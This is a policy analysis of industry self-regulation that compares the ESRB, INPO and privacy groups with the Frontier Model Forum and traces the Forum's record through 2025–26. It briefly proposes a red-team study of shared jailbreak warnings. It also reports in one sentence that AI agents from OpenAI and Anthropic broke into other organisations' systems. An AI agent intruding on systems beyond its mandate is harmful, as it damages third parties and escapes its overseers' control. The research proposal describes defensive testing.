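Starting in 2000, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops and cinemas without a parent to try to buy entertainment meant for older customers. The game industry's ratings board, the ESRB, rates such games M, for players aged 17 and over. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

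| Survey | M-rated games | Music CDs with a warning label | Tickets to R-rated films | R-rated DVDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 85 | 46 | Not tested |
| 2001 | 78 | 90 | 48 | Not tested |
| 2003 | 69 | 83 | 36 | 81 |
| 2005–06 | 42 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2008 | 20 | About half | 35 | About half |
| 2009 | 20 | 72 | 28 | 54 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 64 | 33 | 38 |
| 2012 | 13 | 47 | 24 | 30 |

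In the first survey, in 2000, a child could buy an M-rated game as easily as a CD with a warning label. By 2012 M-rated games were the hardest of the four products surveyed for a child to buy. The ESRB had already been rating games for six years by 2000, so the ratings alone had done little to keep these games from children. Publishers had to label their games, but shops did not yet have much reason to ask a customer's age.

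The shops' general carefulness doesn't explain the difference, because some chains that sold several of these products were stricter about games. In the FTC's 2008 survey, the electronics chain Best Buy turned away 80 percent of the children who tried to buy games, but only 47 percent of those who tried to buy CDs and 38 percent of those who tried to buy R-rated DVDs. In the 2012 survey, Target refused all 37 attempts to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to half of the children who asked.

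The ESRB gives much of the credit to its Retail Council, a group of shops that agree to enforce the ratings. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) confirms that most large game retailers belonged and accepted undercover checks twice a year. In the 2005–06 survey, national chains sold games to 35 percent of the children and local shops to 63 percent. That fits the ESRB's account, though big chains also have more training and more to lose from bad publicity.

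The government deserves credit too. The FTC's later surveys named individual chains, so a careless chain could expect the press to report its failures. Politicians also worried more about games. *Survey: Fewer Kids Able to Buy Mature Games*, a Reuters story that the Los Angeles Times carried in March 2006, noted that many state and federal lawmakers wanted to ban sales of violent or sexually explicit games to minors. The ESRB and the government were more effective together than either would have been alone, because the ESRB gave shops a clear rule and a way to check that their staff followed it, while the FTC and lawmakers gave shops a reason to enforce it.

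The improvement was also limited to physical shops. In 2009 the FTC tried to buy M-rated games online with gift cards that a child could have bought with cash, and all six retailers it tested allowed the sale. The ESRB had not rated most mobile phone games.

### Members and non-members of the Forum

Nobody has published evidence about the Frontier Model Forum comparable to the accident statistics and case histories that Simpson and colleagues used from aviation and nuclear power. The closest substitutes are the companies' frontier AI frameworks and the grades that outside groups give them.

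All six members have published a framework, but so have several companies outside the Forum. The research group METR counted twelve companies with one by the end of 2025. Half were members, and the others were xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had not published one. The Future of Life Institute graded eight developers that year, though not Amazon or Microsoft:

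| Company | Forum member | First framework | Grade, July 2025 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 | C | C+ |
| Google | Yes | May 2024 | C− | C |
| Meta | Yes | February 2025 | D | D |
| xAI | No | February 2025, as a draft | D | D |
| Zhipu | No | None by the end of 2025 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | None by the end of 2025 | F | D |
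| Alibaba | No | None by the end of 2025 | Not graded | D− |

Members did better on average, but only because of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta got the same grades as xAI despite having belonged to the Forum for more than a year. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, also found small differences in 2025, giving Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google 20 and xAI 18. By summer 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute had given xAI a failing grade but not Meta.

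Even a large gap between the safety grades of members and non-members would not show that the Forum caused it. In the chemical industry, dirtier companies tended to join, which made the programme look less effective than it was. The Forum's admission rules make it look more effective, because they require the kind of published safety guidelines that graders reward. The three companies with the best grades are also rich American firms that had large safety teams before the Forum existed.

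The timing of the frameworks is better explained by a promise to governments than by the Forum. Microsoft helped to found the Forum but did not publish a framework until February 2025, a year and a half later. Amazon and Meta published theirs in the same month, and so did xAI. All four had promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to have one ready for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Forum may still have helped its members write better frameworks. Since January 2026 California law has required large developers to publish frameworks, so having one no longer reveals much about a company's own choices.

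### A study that could find an effect

The Forum's effect is hard to measure by comparing companies before and after they joined. Only Amazon and Meta have joined since the founding, and they did so in the same month as the Seoul summit, so any change in their behavior could have come from joining or from the summit.

The Forum could learn more by experimenting with its own warnings. Suppose its members find 200 minor jailbreaks in a year. The Forum could pick 100 at random to share with every member immediately, and hold back the other 100 for 30 days. At the end of each 30-day period, an independent tester would try the jailbreaks on every member's models. If members had blocked 70 percent of the jailbreaks they had been warned about and 45 percent of the rest, the warnings would account for the difference of 25 percentage points, since random selection should make the two groups otherwise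 alike. The Forum would have to leave out dangerous jailbreaks, because delaying those warnings could do harm.

The experiment would measure the effect of the warnings but not of the Forum's guidance, which researchers could test by copying the FTC's shoppers. The Forum's new framework for rating jailbreaks covers cyberattacks and is still open for comment, so researchers can still record how companies behave before it takes effect. They could report similar jailbreaks to members and non-members now, time the repairs, and repeat the test a year after the final version appears. As a comparison, they should also include jailbreaks that extract dangerous biology. If members became faster than non-members at fixing the hacking jailbreaks but not the biological ones, the framework would be the most likely reason, much as the difference between games and DVDs at Best Buy pointed to something specific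 to games.

Because there are only six members, one company's decision to hire more security staff could distort the result, so the researchers would have to report each company separately. They would also need the companies' cooperation, because a developer can close the account of anyone it catches trying to get around its safeguards. The FTC didn't have this problem, since it could send teenagers into any shop.

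## What became of earlier bodies when the threat eased?

Two American privacy groups won the Federal Trade Commission's approval around 2000. One closed in less than four years, and the other shrank to two members in just over two years. The ESRB, which rates video games, and INPO, which inspects nuclear plants, have outlasted the political crises that produced them by decades, mainly because shops, insurers and a regulator came to depend on their work. No one outside the privacy groups' industries relied on those groups in the same way.

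### The data brokers' group

In the autumn of 1996, look-up services began to attract bad publicity in the United States. These companies sell information for finding or identifying a person. One advertised a database of names, addresses, telephone numbers and Social Security numbers covering 160 million people. Three senators asked the FTC to study the business. At the FTC's workshop the following June, the companies announced the Individual Reference Services Group (IRSG), and in December they adopted rules.

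The preamble to the Individual Reference Services Group's *Individual Reference Services Industry Principles* (1997) gives "heightened interest in the industry's practices" as the reason for the principles. In a commentary published with them, the group (1997) called self-regulation the most effective and efficient way to reduce the risks. It added that nobody had found a case of identity fraud caused by misuse of a look-up service.

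Members of the Individual Reference Services Group (IRSG) agreed not to give the general public Social Security numbers, birth dates or mothers' maiden names from private sources such as credit files. An outside reviewer would check each member once a year, and the results would be public. Members that supplied data would refuse to sell it to companies that broke the rules. This looked like a strong sanction because the group represented all three national credit bureaus, according to the IRSG (2000). The bureaus sold credit headers, the identifying details at the top of a credit report, which many look-up services needed. The FTC expected the rules to influence virtually the whole industry and recommended giving the group a chance to prove itself. It mainly objected that people still couldn't check the public records a company held about them for errors.

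The group announced its closure in September 2001. Its lawyer, Ron Plesser, said it made no sense to keep a voluntary programme when the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial companies, regulated the same information. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history of these groups from the consumer organisation World Privacy Forum, calls this explanation deceptive. It argues that look-up services were not financial institutions under the Act, which was almost two years old by then. It also cites reports from the time that members no longer wanted to pay for an expensive organisation once they stopped fearing legislation.

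The industry's explanation is more plausible than that. Congress passed the Act in November 1999, but Chief Marketer's *Trans Union, IRSG Lose Battle to Stay Gramm-Leach-Bliley Implementation* reported that companies did not have to follow its data-sharing rules until 1 July 2001. The group closed about two months after that date. It had gone to court to keep credit headers out of the rules, and had lost in April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Individual Reference Services Group, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2001) also contradicts part of Gellman and Dixon's argument. The court held that Trans Union, a credit bureau and a member of the group, was a financial institution under the Act. The FTC's *Financial Privacy* explains that the rules also bind companies that receive customers' financial information but are not financial institutions. The law therefore covered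 the data that mattered most to the group's programme.

Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Act covers data resellers only for information that a financial institution has supplied or obtained. The Act also allowed companies to share data for purposes such as preventing fraud. The new law was a good reason for the group to rewrite its rules but a weaker reason to close. Gellman and Dixon are probably right that members would have kept paying if they had still been worried about Congress.

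The yearly reviews were a better clue to the group's coming end than its membership. Gellman and Dixon found signs on the group's website that some members had been reviewed, but the group had not posted the reports there. The group listed 14 members on its website in January 1999, and the court named 14 in April 2001, although Experian, one of the three credit bureaus, appears only on the first list. Pfeifle reports in *FTC Calls for Legislative Action to Regulate Data Brokers* that in 2014 the FTC asked Congress for a law on data brokers and described the group as a "short-lived" experiment.

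### The advertisers' group

A network advertiser places advertisements on many unrelated websites. It stores a cookie, a small identifying file, in each visitor's browser so that it can recognise the browser across sites and build a profile of the user's interests. In 1999 DoubleClick, the largest network advertiser, bought a database of mail-order catalogue purchases. People feared at the time that a merger of this kind could attach real names to browsing histories, according to an executive of the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) quoted in HostingAdvice's *NAI Regulates Data Collection to Benefit Industry and Consumers*. The advertisers announced the NAI at an FTC workshop that November.

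They published their rules in July 2000. A user could opt out of profiling by clicking a link, which stored another cookie to record the choice. A user who later deleted all cookies, perhaps to protect their privacy, also deleted the opt-out. Members promised not to build profiles from sensitive medical or financial data about identifiable people, and to submit to an outside enforcement programme or publish independent audits.

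In the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000), the majority of commissioners praised the rules and noted that members accounted for more than 90 percent of the industry by revenue and by advertisements served. They still asked Congress for a law, because self-regulation could not deal with "recalcitrant and bad actors", newcomers or members that dropped out. Orson Swindle dissented, objecting that his colleagues could not say who the other 10 percent were. He also feared that asking for a law would discourage industries from regulating themselves.

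Congress did not pass the law, and in October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon to recommend a general one on online privacy. Dixon (2007), in *The Network Advertising Initiative*, used archived copies of the NAI's website to reconstruct its membership:

| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | 10 | None |
| November 2000 | 12 | None |
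| November 2001 | 5 | None |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | None |

Associate members did not have to follow the rules. Dixon runs the World Privacy Forum and was campaigning for stronger protections, but anyone can check the counts against the archived pages.

The first fall in membership, from 12 to five, was less serious than it looks. The Network Advertising Initiative's *Annual Report 2025* attributes that year's losses largely to consolidation in the industry, and the same explanation fits much of the 2001 losses, when the dot-com crash was destroying advertising companies. Five of the 12 members in November 2000 belonged to the internet holding company CMGI and two to DoubleClick, so the 12 had only seven owners. A year later, CMGI was leaving the business, two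 other members had merged, and the parent of another had gone bankrupt. L90, which had joined in the meantime, sold its technology business to DoubleClick, as InternetNews' *NAI to Develop "Web Bug" Standard* reported. Most of the fall also came before Muris spoke.

Consolidation is a much weaker explanation for what happened in 2002. 24/7 Media, a founder that still ran an advertising network, went from full member to associate and remained an associate until at least November 2003. A year later it was a full member again. For about two years, the NAI had listed it without requiring it to follow its rules.

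Most of the companies that started up after the crash didn't join the NAI. In 2007 Alan Chapell, an industry consultant, estimated that at least 50 companies offered advertising based on people's behaviour, and that about ten of them were full members. This isn't directly comparable with the FTC's 90 percent, because ten large companies can earn most of an industry's revenue. But the other 40 or so could still hold data on someone who had opted out through the NAI.

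In 2005 the associates included several companies that the rules should have kept out. They made adware, software that shows advertisements on a person's computer and often arrives without clear consent. Two of them, Direct Revenue and 180solutions, later paid $1.5 million and $3 million to settle FTC charges.

### How the checks shrank

The NAI had hired TRUSTe, a company that certifies websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. In March 2002 TRUSTe reported that it had received 30 complaints, all about opt-out cookies. From January 2003 it published only the number it had resolved, and from January 2005 it no longer said what they were about. In September 2006 it stopped reporting on the NAI altogether. During 2005 TRUSTe was also an associate member of the group it was supposed to oversee. Dixon found no public evidence that anyone had audited a member.

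TRUSTe may have had an innocent reason for the last step, since it resolved fewer than ten complaints a month in 2006. But it had resolved 72 in November 2005 and 66 that December, and outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong or whether anyone had fixed it.

The NAI's rules didn't change in those years either, but by 2007 companies could track people with files stored by the Flash video player, which an ordinary opt-out cookie did not affect. Dixon did not know whether any NAI members used these files, but the rules would not have stopped them from doing so.

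### The revival

The FTC returned to the subject with a public meeting in November 2007 and proposed its own principles a month later. In April 2008 the NAI published draft new rules for public comment, which it had not done with its first set. It had adopted the update by early 2009, when FTC staff issued their final report. Jon Leibowitz, an FTC commissioner, warned that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked, according to *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*, a commentary by CDT, a digital rights group in Washington. HostingAdvice later put the NAI's membership at more than 100.

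The FTC was only partly responsible for the recovery. Full membership had already risen from two to eight by November 2006, a year before the public meeting, as online advertising became profitable again. The Network Advertising Initiative's *History of the NAI* describes an organisation that has grown since 2000 into one of the industry's leading voices, which is accurate if one compares 2000 with the present but leaves out the decline and recovery in between.

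The revived NAI has lasted much longer than the original. In 2025 it kept 92 percent of its members and added four. But Gellman and Dixon wrote in 2011 that nobody could judge the new version fairly until the pressure to regulate had faded, and it hasn't. California passed a general privacy law in 2018, and many other states have followed.

### Who still needed the ESRB

In February 1994 Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission on video game ratings. The industry presented its plan for the ESRB that summer, and Congress dropped the bill. Politicians returned to violent games after the Columbine school shooting in 1999 and the *Grand Theft Auto* scandal of 2005, so these years are a poor test of whether the ESRB could survive without the threat of regulation.

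A better test came in June 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors, ruling that games have the same constitutional protection as books. This removed most of the threat that a state or Congress would regulate sales in the industry's place. If shops had been checking ages only to prevent such a law, they could now have become less strict. But the FTC's undercover teenagers found it no easier to buy adult-rated games in 2012 than in the last survey before the ruling. One survey a year later can't rule out a slower decline in enforcement, and the FTC does not appear to have published another since.

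Shops had little reason to stop using the ratings once the threat eased, because parents would still have blamed them for selling a child the wrong game. Console makers wanted parents to trust their machines. Publishers found one national rating easier than arguing with each chain about what it would stock. They also pay the ESRB a fee to rate a boxed game, so its income depends on a service they need and not only on their concern about politics.

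The ESRB has also adapted to changes in how games are sold. As sales moved from shops to downloads, it helped set up a system in 2013 that automatically rates games based on developers' answers to a free questionnaire. Google, Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony use it in their online stores. When senators began asking about games that sell random prizes for real money, the ESRB added a label for in-game purchases in 2018.

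### Who still needed INPO

INPO's members still fear the next accident, insurers still use its ratings, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies on INPO for a job that Congress gave the commission.

In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue rules on training for nuclear plant workers. INPO was already accrediting plants' training programmes, so the NRC issued a policy statement that endorsed INPO's work and imposed no binding rules. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had meant binding rules. The NRC adopted them in 1993, but a plant can still satisfy them by keeping its INPO accreditation. If INPO closed, the NRC would need another way to check training at every plant in the country.

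After the lawsuit, the NRC based the new training duty on work INPO was already doing. The suit could have ended INPO's role in training, as the financial privacy law helped to end the data brokers' group. A law can make an industry body unnecessary or give it a permanent role, depending on whether officials decide to use it.

INPO has never had a long period of calm, though. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, workers found a corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011. INPO's survival shows that a body can outlast the political crisis that created it, but not that it would continue if the danger passed.

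### Gatekeepers and regulators

Having gatekeepers that could refuse to deal with rule-breakers doesn't by itself explain why the ESRB survived, because the data brokers' body, the IRSG, had them too. Its credit bureaus had agreed to cut off companies that broke the rules, but every refusal would have lost them a sale. No customer was likely to punish them for supplying the wrong company, whereas a toy shop that sells a violent game to a child may hear from an angry parent. Console makers helped to found the ESRB and credit bureaus belonged to the IRSG, so a gatekeeper's own reason to keep refusing mattered more than its independence from the industry body.

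The Comics Code Authority survived for decades after the Senate lost interest in comics, until wholesalers lost their hold on the trade. American comic-book publishers set it up in 1954, while the Senate was investigating whether comics caused juvenile crime. Wholesalers refused to distribute most comics without its seal, so publishers submitted to its rules, which included a ban on vampires. But from the 1970s onward, more and more readers bought their comics in specialist shops, which didn't require the seal. Marvel left in 2001, and the last publishers followed in 2011.

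Standing regulators help to explain why INPO and FINRA have lasted. The Safe Harbor programme is an exception. In 2000 the US Commerce Department and the European Commission agreed that American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they certified each year that they met certain privacy standards. The department kept the list of certified companies. Studies in 2001, 2004 and 2008 found that many of them did not comply, and Gellman and Dixon found little sign that the department responded beyond adding a disclaimer to its website. The programme had stopped restraining many of its participants long before the European Union's highest court invalidated it in 2015.

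The FTC was also a standing regulator, and its powers may even have encouraged companies to leave the NAI. It can act against a company that breaks a public promise, because a false promise deceives customers. A member that ignored the NAI's rules therefore took a legal risk, which it could avoid by leaving or becoming an associate, because it would then no longer be promising to follow them.

### Reputation, staff and cost

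Fear for a shared reputation explains the nuclear industry's cooperation well, but it did not hold the network advertisers together. In early 2000, DoubleClick's plan to combine its catalogue data with people's browsing histories caused an outcry, and the FTC investigated. One company had brought trouble on the whole industry, as a single reactor accident could, yet members were leaving the advertisers' group within two years. The FTC had noted that network advertisers are mostly invisible to the people they profile, who see only the website they are visiting. Someone harmed by a profile may never learn that it exists or which company compiled it, whereas people remember a meltdown for decades and know who owned the reactor.

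Permanent staff may help a body to resist its members. INPO's employees make their careers in inspecting plants and take professional pride in the work, and its president was willing to tell a member's board that its executives were the problem. But staff who depend on members for their wages can't keep a body going after the members lose interest. The BBBOnline privacy programme was backed by a professional organisation, the Council of Better Business Bureaus. It verified companies' practices, settled disputes under 17 pages of procedures and published statistics on the results. It had licensed 244 companies by 2000, but stopped taking applications in 2007. Gellman and Dixon suspect that it required more than most companies were willing to do. Staff may still keep a body ready for a revival. The NAI had an executive director when its membership collapsed and later recovered, while the data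 brokers' group, whose public spokesman was an outside lawyer, never reopened.

Companies will pay a lot for a body that saves them money, but they may not bother to attend the meetings of an inexpensive one that doesn't. The Online Privacy Alliance, founded in 1998 by more than 60 companies and associations, asked very little of its members. Its guidelines on privacy policies ran to about 530 words and those on enforcement to fewer than 1,300. Gellman and Dixon found little or no activity after 2001. INPO costs its members far more, and they all still pay. Membership costs about $1.26 million a year for each reactor, and it pays for itself if INPO prevents one $10 million emergency shutdown there every eight years. Members of the data brokers' group did drop an expensive body, if the reports of its cost were right.

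Each explanation has exceptions, and there are too few cases to measure how much each one matters. The best single guide to a body's survival is whether outsiders would have to take over its work if it closed. Shops would have to judge games themselves, the NRC would have to check more training, and the SEC would have to police more than 3,000 brokerages. When the data brokers' group closed, nobody had to take over its work. The main exception is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. It has lasted even though few outsiders depend on it, probably because American chemical companies must take part to belong to their trade association, which also lobbies for them.

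### Early signs of fading

Gellman and Dixon list features that most of the failed privacy groups shared, including boards with no outside directors, rules written without public input and members who could leave at any time. These are reasonable criticisms, but INPO has no public directors either, so such features can't show on their own which bodies will fade. It is more useful to watch for changes after the pressure drops. The histories above suggest five:

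- Membership falls, or members move into a category with fewer duties. Owners are a better measure than names, because mergers shorten a list without anyone leaving. It also helps to compare the list with the number of companies in the business, since newcomers may never join. This sign would have caught the NAI in 2002, but not the data brokers' group, which still had 14 members a few months before it closed.
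- The budget falls faster than the work. In March 2001 the Privacy Leadership Initiative, whose members included IBM and Ford, announced a campaign worth $30 million to $40 million. By July 2002 it had handed its activities to other organisations. A smaller budget is not a bad sign by itself, since INPO's has shrunk in real terms and it still visits every plant.
- The body checks its members less often, or publishes less about what it finds. This was the clearest sign in both privacy groups, and an outsider could have seen it without any inside information. TRUSTe's reports on the NAI lost detail in three steps over less than four years.
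- Companies send less senior people. The evidence for this sign is thinner, because no good record survives of who represented the privacy groups' members as they faded. But chief executives still sit on INPO's board more than four decades after Three Mile Island, and a company that replaces its chief executive with a junior manager has probably decided that the body matters less.
- The industry founds a new body each time pressure returns, instead of repairing the old one. Internet companies and advertisers created the Online Privacy Alliance in 1998, the NAI in 1999 and the Privacy Leadership Initiative in 2000. In July 2009, with the FTC active again, five other trade associations announced their own principles for online advertising, which the Network Advertising Initiative (2009) applauded. The NAI's original rules required members to follow the Alliance's guidelines, and they still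 did so in 2007, years after the Alliance had gone quiet. A new body can also be a sign of health if it does something the old one couldn't. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators founded a world association in 1989 to bring INPO's methods to plants in other countries, and INPO carried on inspecting American ones.

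## Did the Forum weaken when American pressure eased in 2025?

The Frontier Model Forum kept all its members and most of its activity in 2025, when the federal government stopped pressing AI developers to accept rules. Its six members signed their information-sharing agreement two months after President Trump repealed the main federal order on AI, and the Forum published as much guidance in the first half of 2025 as in the second half of 2024. It then published none for nearly six months. This record counts against the idea that the Forum existed only to hold off a federal law. But California, New York and the European Union were all working on rules that year, so the companies still had laws to prepare for.

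### Where the pressure fell

| Date | Event | Effect on the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Falls in California |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump repeals the federal AI order of 2023 | Falls in Washington |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | States remain free to act |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice | Rises in Europe |
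| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | Rises in Europe |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Rises in California |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Might fall in the states |
| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the amended RAISE Act | Rises in New York |
| May 2026 | Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to federal reviews of their models | Rises in Washington |

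SB 1047 would have been the strictest American law on frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors every year, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought the amended version would probably do more good than harm. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger.

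President Biden's October 2023 federal order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. Its repeal removed that duty but did not end federal testing. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and continued testing models by agreement with their developers. The Center was among the partners that helped OpenAI look for weaknesses in GPT-5 before the model's launch that August. A developer could now refuse such tests without breaking any federal law.

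In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. If the ban had become law, American companies would have faced almost no pressure at home, and the next few years would have been a much better test of the Forum.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It has no audit or shutdown requirement, but large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models above SB 1047's computing threshold. Rijo notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue and computing thresholds.

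The European rules cover more models. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 models from 12 developers at or above that threshold in June 2025. Five of the Forum's six members signed the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, and the sixth, Meta, refused. From August 2026, the law allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. For Microsoft that could mean about $8.5 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

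Trump's order of December 2025 told federal agencies to discourage state laws that the administration considered burdensome. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* called the order legally dubious. It could direct federal lawyers to sue states but could not repeal their laws, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned.

Officials grew more worried during 2026. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI that could greatly strengthen cyberattacks was months rather than years from public release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*). That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In September, a Techdirt article by Glyn Moody (listed under *frontier ai*) described a growing number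 of researchers calling for a slowdown.

Federal pressure was therefore low for about sixteen months, from January 2025 to May 2026. State pressure was at its weakest for only about the first half of that time, until Newsom signed SB 53, and even during those months legislators in California and New York were working on bills.

### What each explanation predicts

If the Forum existed only to prevent a federal law, its members had much less reason to support it after January 2025. One would then expect some members to have left or paid less, the Forum to have published less, and projects that needed the companies' cooperation to have stalled. Companies might also have replaced their directors with more junior people. The online advertisers' group declined in much the same way after 2001, losing members and then publishing less about complaints.

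If the companies valued the Forum for its own work, they would have kept funding it under a new American president, finished the projects they had begun and started others they found useful.

One problem with the first prediction is that Forum membership is cheap. Suppose a company pays $500,000 a year and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Congress will seriously consider a strict law within the next few years. If a working Forum would then save the company $50 million, membership is worth $5 million, or ten years' fees, even to a company with no interest in the Forum's work. A neglected Forum might also be hard to revive in time. A company that cared only about federal law could therefore sensibly keep paying through a quiet period. Better evidence is whether members kept giving the Forum things that are harder to spare than money, such as their experts' time or information about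 their own weaknesses.

### The Forum's record

The table is arranged by the Forum's fiscal years, which run from July to June. The publication counts include the issue briefs, technical reports and research updates on the Forum's publications page. The revenue figures are from the Forum's *Annual Report*.

| | July 2023 to June 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
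| Revenue | $2 million | $3 million | No figure yet |
| Publications, July to December | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Publications, January to June | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Members at the end of the year | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New agreement or workstream | First workstreams | Information-sharing agreement | Nuclear workstream |
| AI Safety Fund | First grant round opens | Calls for second-round proposals | $5.2 million in grants |

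The rise in revenue is weak evidence about 2025, because that fiscal year began in July 2024, before the California veto and the presidential election, and the increase probably came from Amazon and Meta joining. The first full fiscal year after the repeal ran from July 2025 to June 2026. The Forum signed its first tax return seven and a half months after the end of the year it covered, according to Siviq's copy, so the return for 2025–26 may not appear until early 2027.

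The Forum could also have kept working for a while even if its members had lost interest. At the end of June 2024 it had net assets of about $975,000, nearly as much as it had spent in its first year, although it was still owed about half of that.

Membership didn't change in 2025, but members were unlikely to leave because the Frontier Model Forum asks them for a three-year funding commitment. The founders' commitments probably ended in July 2026, and Rijo still counted six members that October. Their decision to stay is better evidence that they value the Forum than the unchanged membership in 2025, but federal pressure had returned by then and may have been why they stayed.

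The information-sharing agreement of March 2025 is the strongest evidence that the companies wanted the Forum for its own sake. They had begun work on the agreement about a year earlier, under Biden, and could easily have abandoned it after the election. No American law required them to tell competitors about weaknesses in their models.

Their reasons may have been partly commercial, though. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled much more expensive American ones, and OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Members later used the Forum to share information about such copying. A company can value a warning about copying without caring much about public safety, so the agreement shows that members found the Forum useful, but not necessarily that they wanted it to make AI safer.

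The AI Safety Fund's grants of November 2025 are weaker evidence, because the Frontier Model Forum had announced the fund two years earlier. But the Forum did take on extra work in June 2025, when it began running the fund directly.

### New subjects and a dropped promise

At the end of 2025 the Forum had four workstreams. By June 2026 the site menu on its *Updates* page listed a fifth, on nuclear risks, and the Forum had published a research update on nuclear security that January. A new workstream doesn't necessarily mean much new work. The *AI-Cyber Workstream* page, for example, lists only one recent publication, a technical report from February 2026. According to the page, experts review everything carefully before release because such documents could help attackers. That review would slow publication in any political climate. AI-cyber risks received more attention in November 2026,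 when the Forum released its framework for rating jailbreaks.

The Forum also changed how it described itself. In 2024 its mission page referred to public benefits related to "AI safety", and by 2026 the wording was "AI safety and security". Governments made similar changes, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Forum's new wording reflected real work, since it had published a brief on protecting models in July 2024. But it also made the Forum easier to present to an administration that disliked the word "safety". If that was a reason for the change, the Forum still cared what governments thought and was adapting to the new one.

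The Forum also dropped its promise of outside advice. In its *Year in Review* (2023), Meserole listed an advisory board among the next steps for 2024. The mission page still promised a global advisory board that year, but the sentence was gone by September 2026. The Forum had already failed to appoint the board in 2023 and 2024, when federal pressure was higher, so the easing of that pressure can't explain the failure. But it may have made dropping the promise seem safe, since few people in Washington were still asking how AI companies governed themselves.

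### Who sat on the board

The companies generally did not replace their directors with more junior people as pressure eased. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton and Anthropic's Michael Sellitto served on the board in the Forum's first fiscal year and were still on it in late 2025.

Google replaced its Forum director with someone at the same level. The first, Nicklas Lundblad, was Google DeepMind's director of public policy, according to the LSE's *AI for Science is at the Heart of Progress* (2024). His replacement, Owen Larter, is a senior director who leads the laboratory's policy and public affairs work worldwide, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Mr Owen Larter*.

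OpenAI's seat did go to someone with a narrower job. Anna Makanju, who held it first, was a vice president who led the company's policy and engagement strategy, according to the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*. By late 2025 the seat belonged to Sasha Baker, the head of national security policy. Baker's field had become more important to the Forum by then, so OpenAI may have been choosing an expert rather than downgrading the post.

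Jack Clark, the most senior director to leave, did so in October 2023, the month Biden signed the federal order, so easing pressure was not the reason.

### The quiet autumn of 2025

Between 4 August 2025 and 27 January 2026 the Forum published no briefs, technical reports or research updates. Its only longer gap until then was in the winter of 2023–24, when it had at most one employee most of the time.

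This gap could be a delayed effect of the change in Washington. A technical report takes months to write, and the Forum probably began several of its 2025 publications in 2024. If the companies had withdrawn their experts in early 2025, the Forum would have kept publishing regularly until the summer and then stopped, which is roughly what happened.

The Forum's later activity fits this explanation less well. It resumed publishing in January 2026, a month after Trump's order against state laws and well before federal pressure returned, and released six publications by the end of June. Members who had lost interest because federal pressure eased had no federal reason to return that winter, although SB 53 had just taken effect in California.

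The Forum also had other work that autumn. It had just finished a series of four technical reports and had to choose the second round of grant recipients. In September it sent the federal standards agency comments on a draft outline for testing AI systems. Because the Forum's staff was so small, this work could explain much of the gap.

The half-year counts also depend on where each half-year starts. With periods that begin in August and February instead of July and January, the counts are four documents from August 2024 to January 2025, seven from February to July 2025, three from August 2025 to January 2026, and six in the next period. Output still drops in late 2025, but the busiest period is the one that began just after Trump took office.

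Much of that work coincided with policy events in Europe. On 7 February 2025 the Forum published a brief on thresholds for safety frameworks, three days before the Paris summit for which its members had promised to have frameworks ready. It also held an event in Paris on frameworks and common global standards. Three of its four technical reports that year appeared while European officials were completing their code of practice, which covered many of the same subjects. The companies may have valued the Forum in 2025 because it helped them prepare for European rules, in which case the drop in federal pressure tested only part of their motive.

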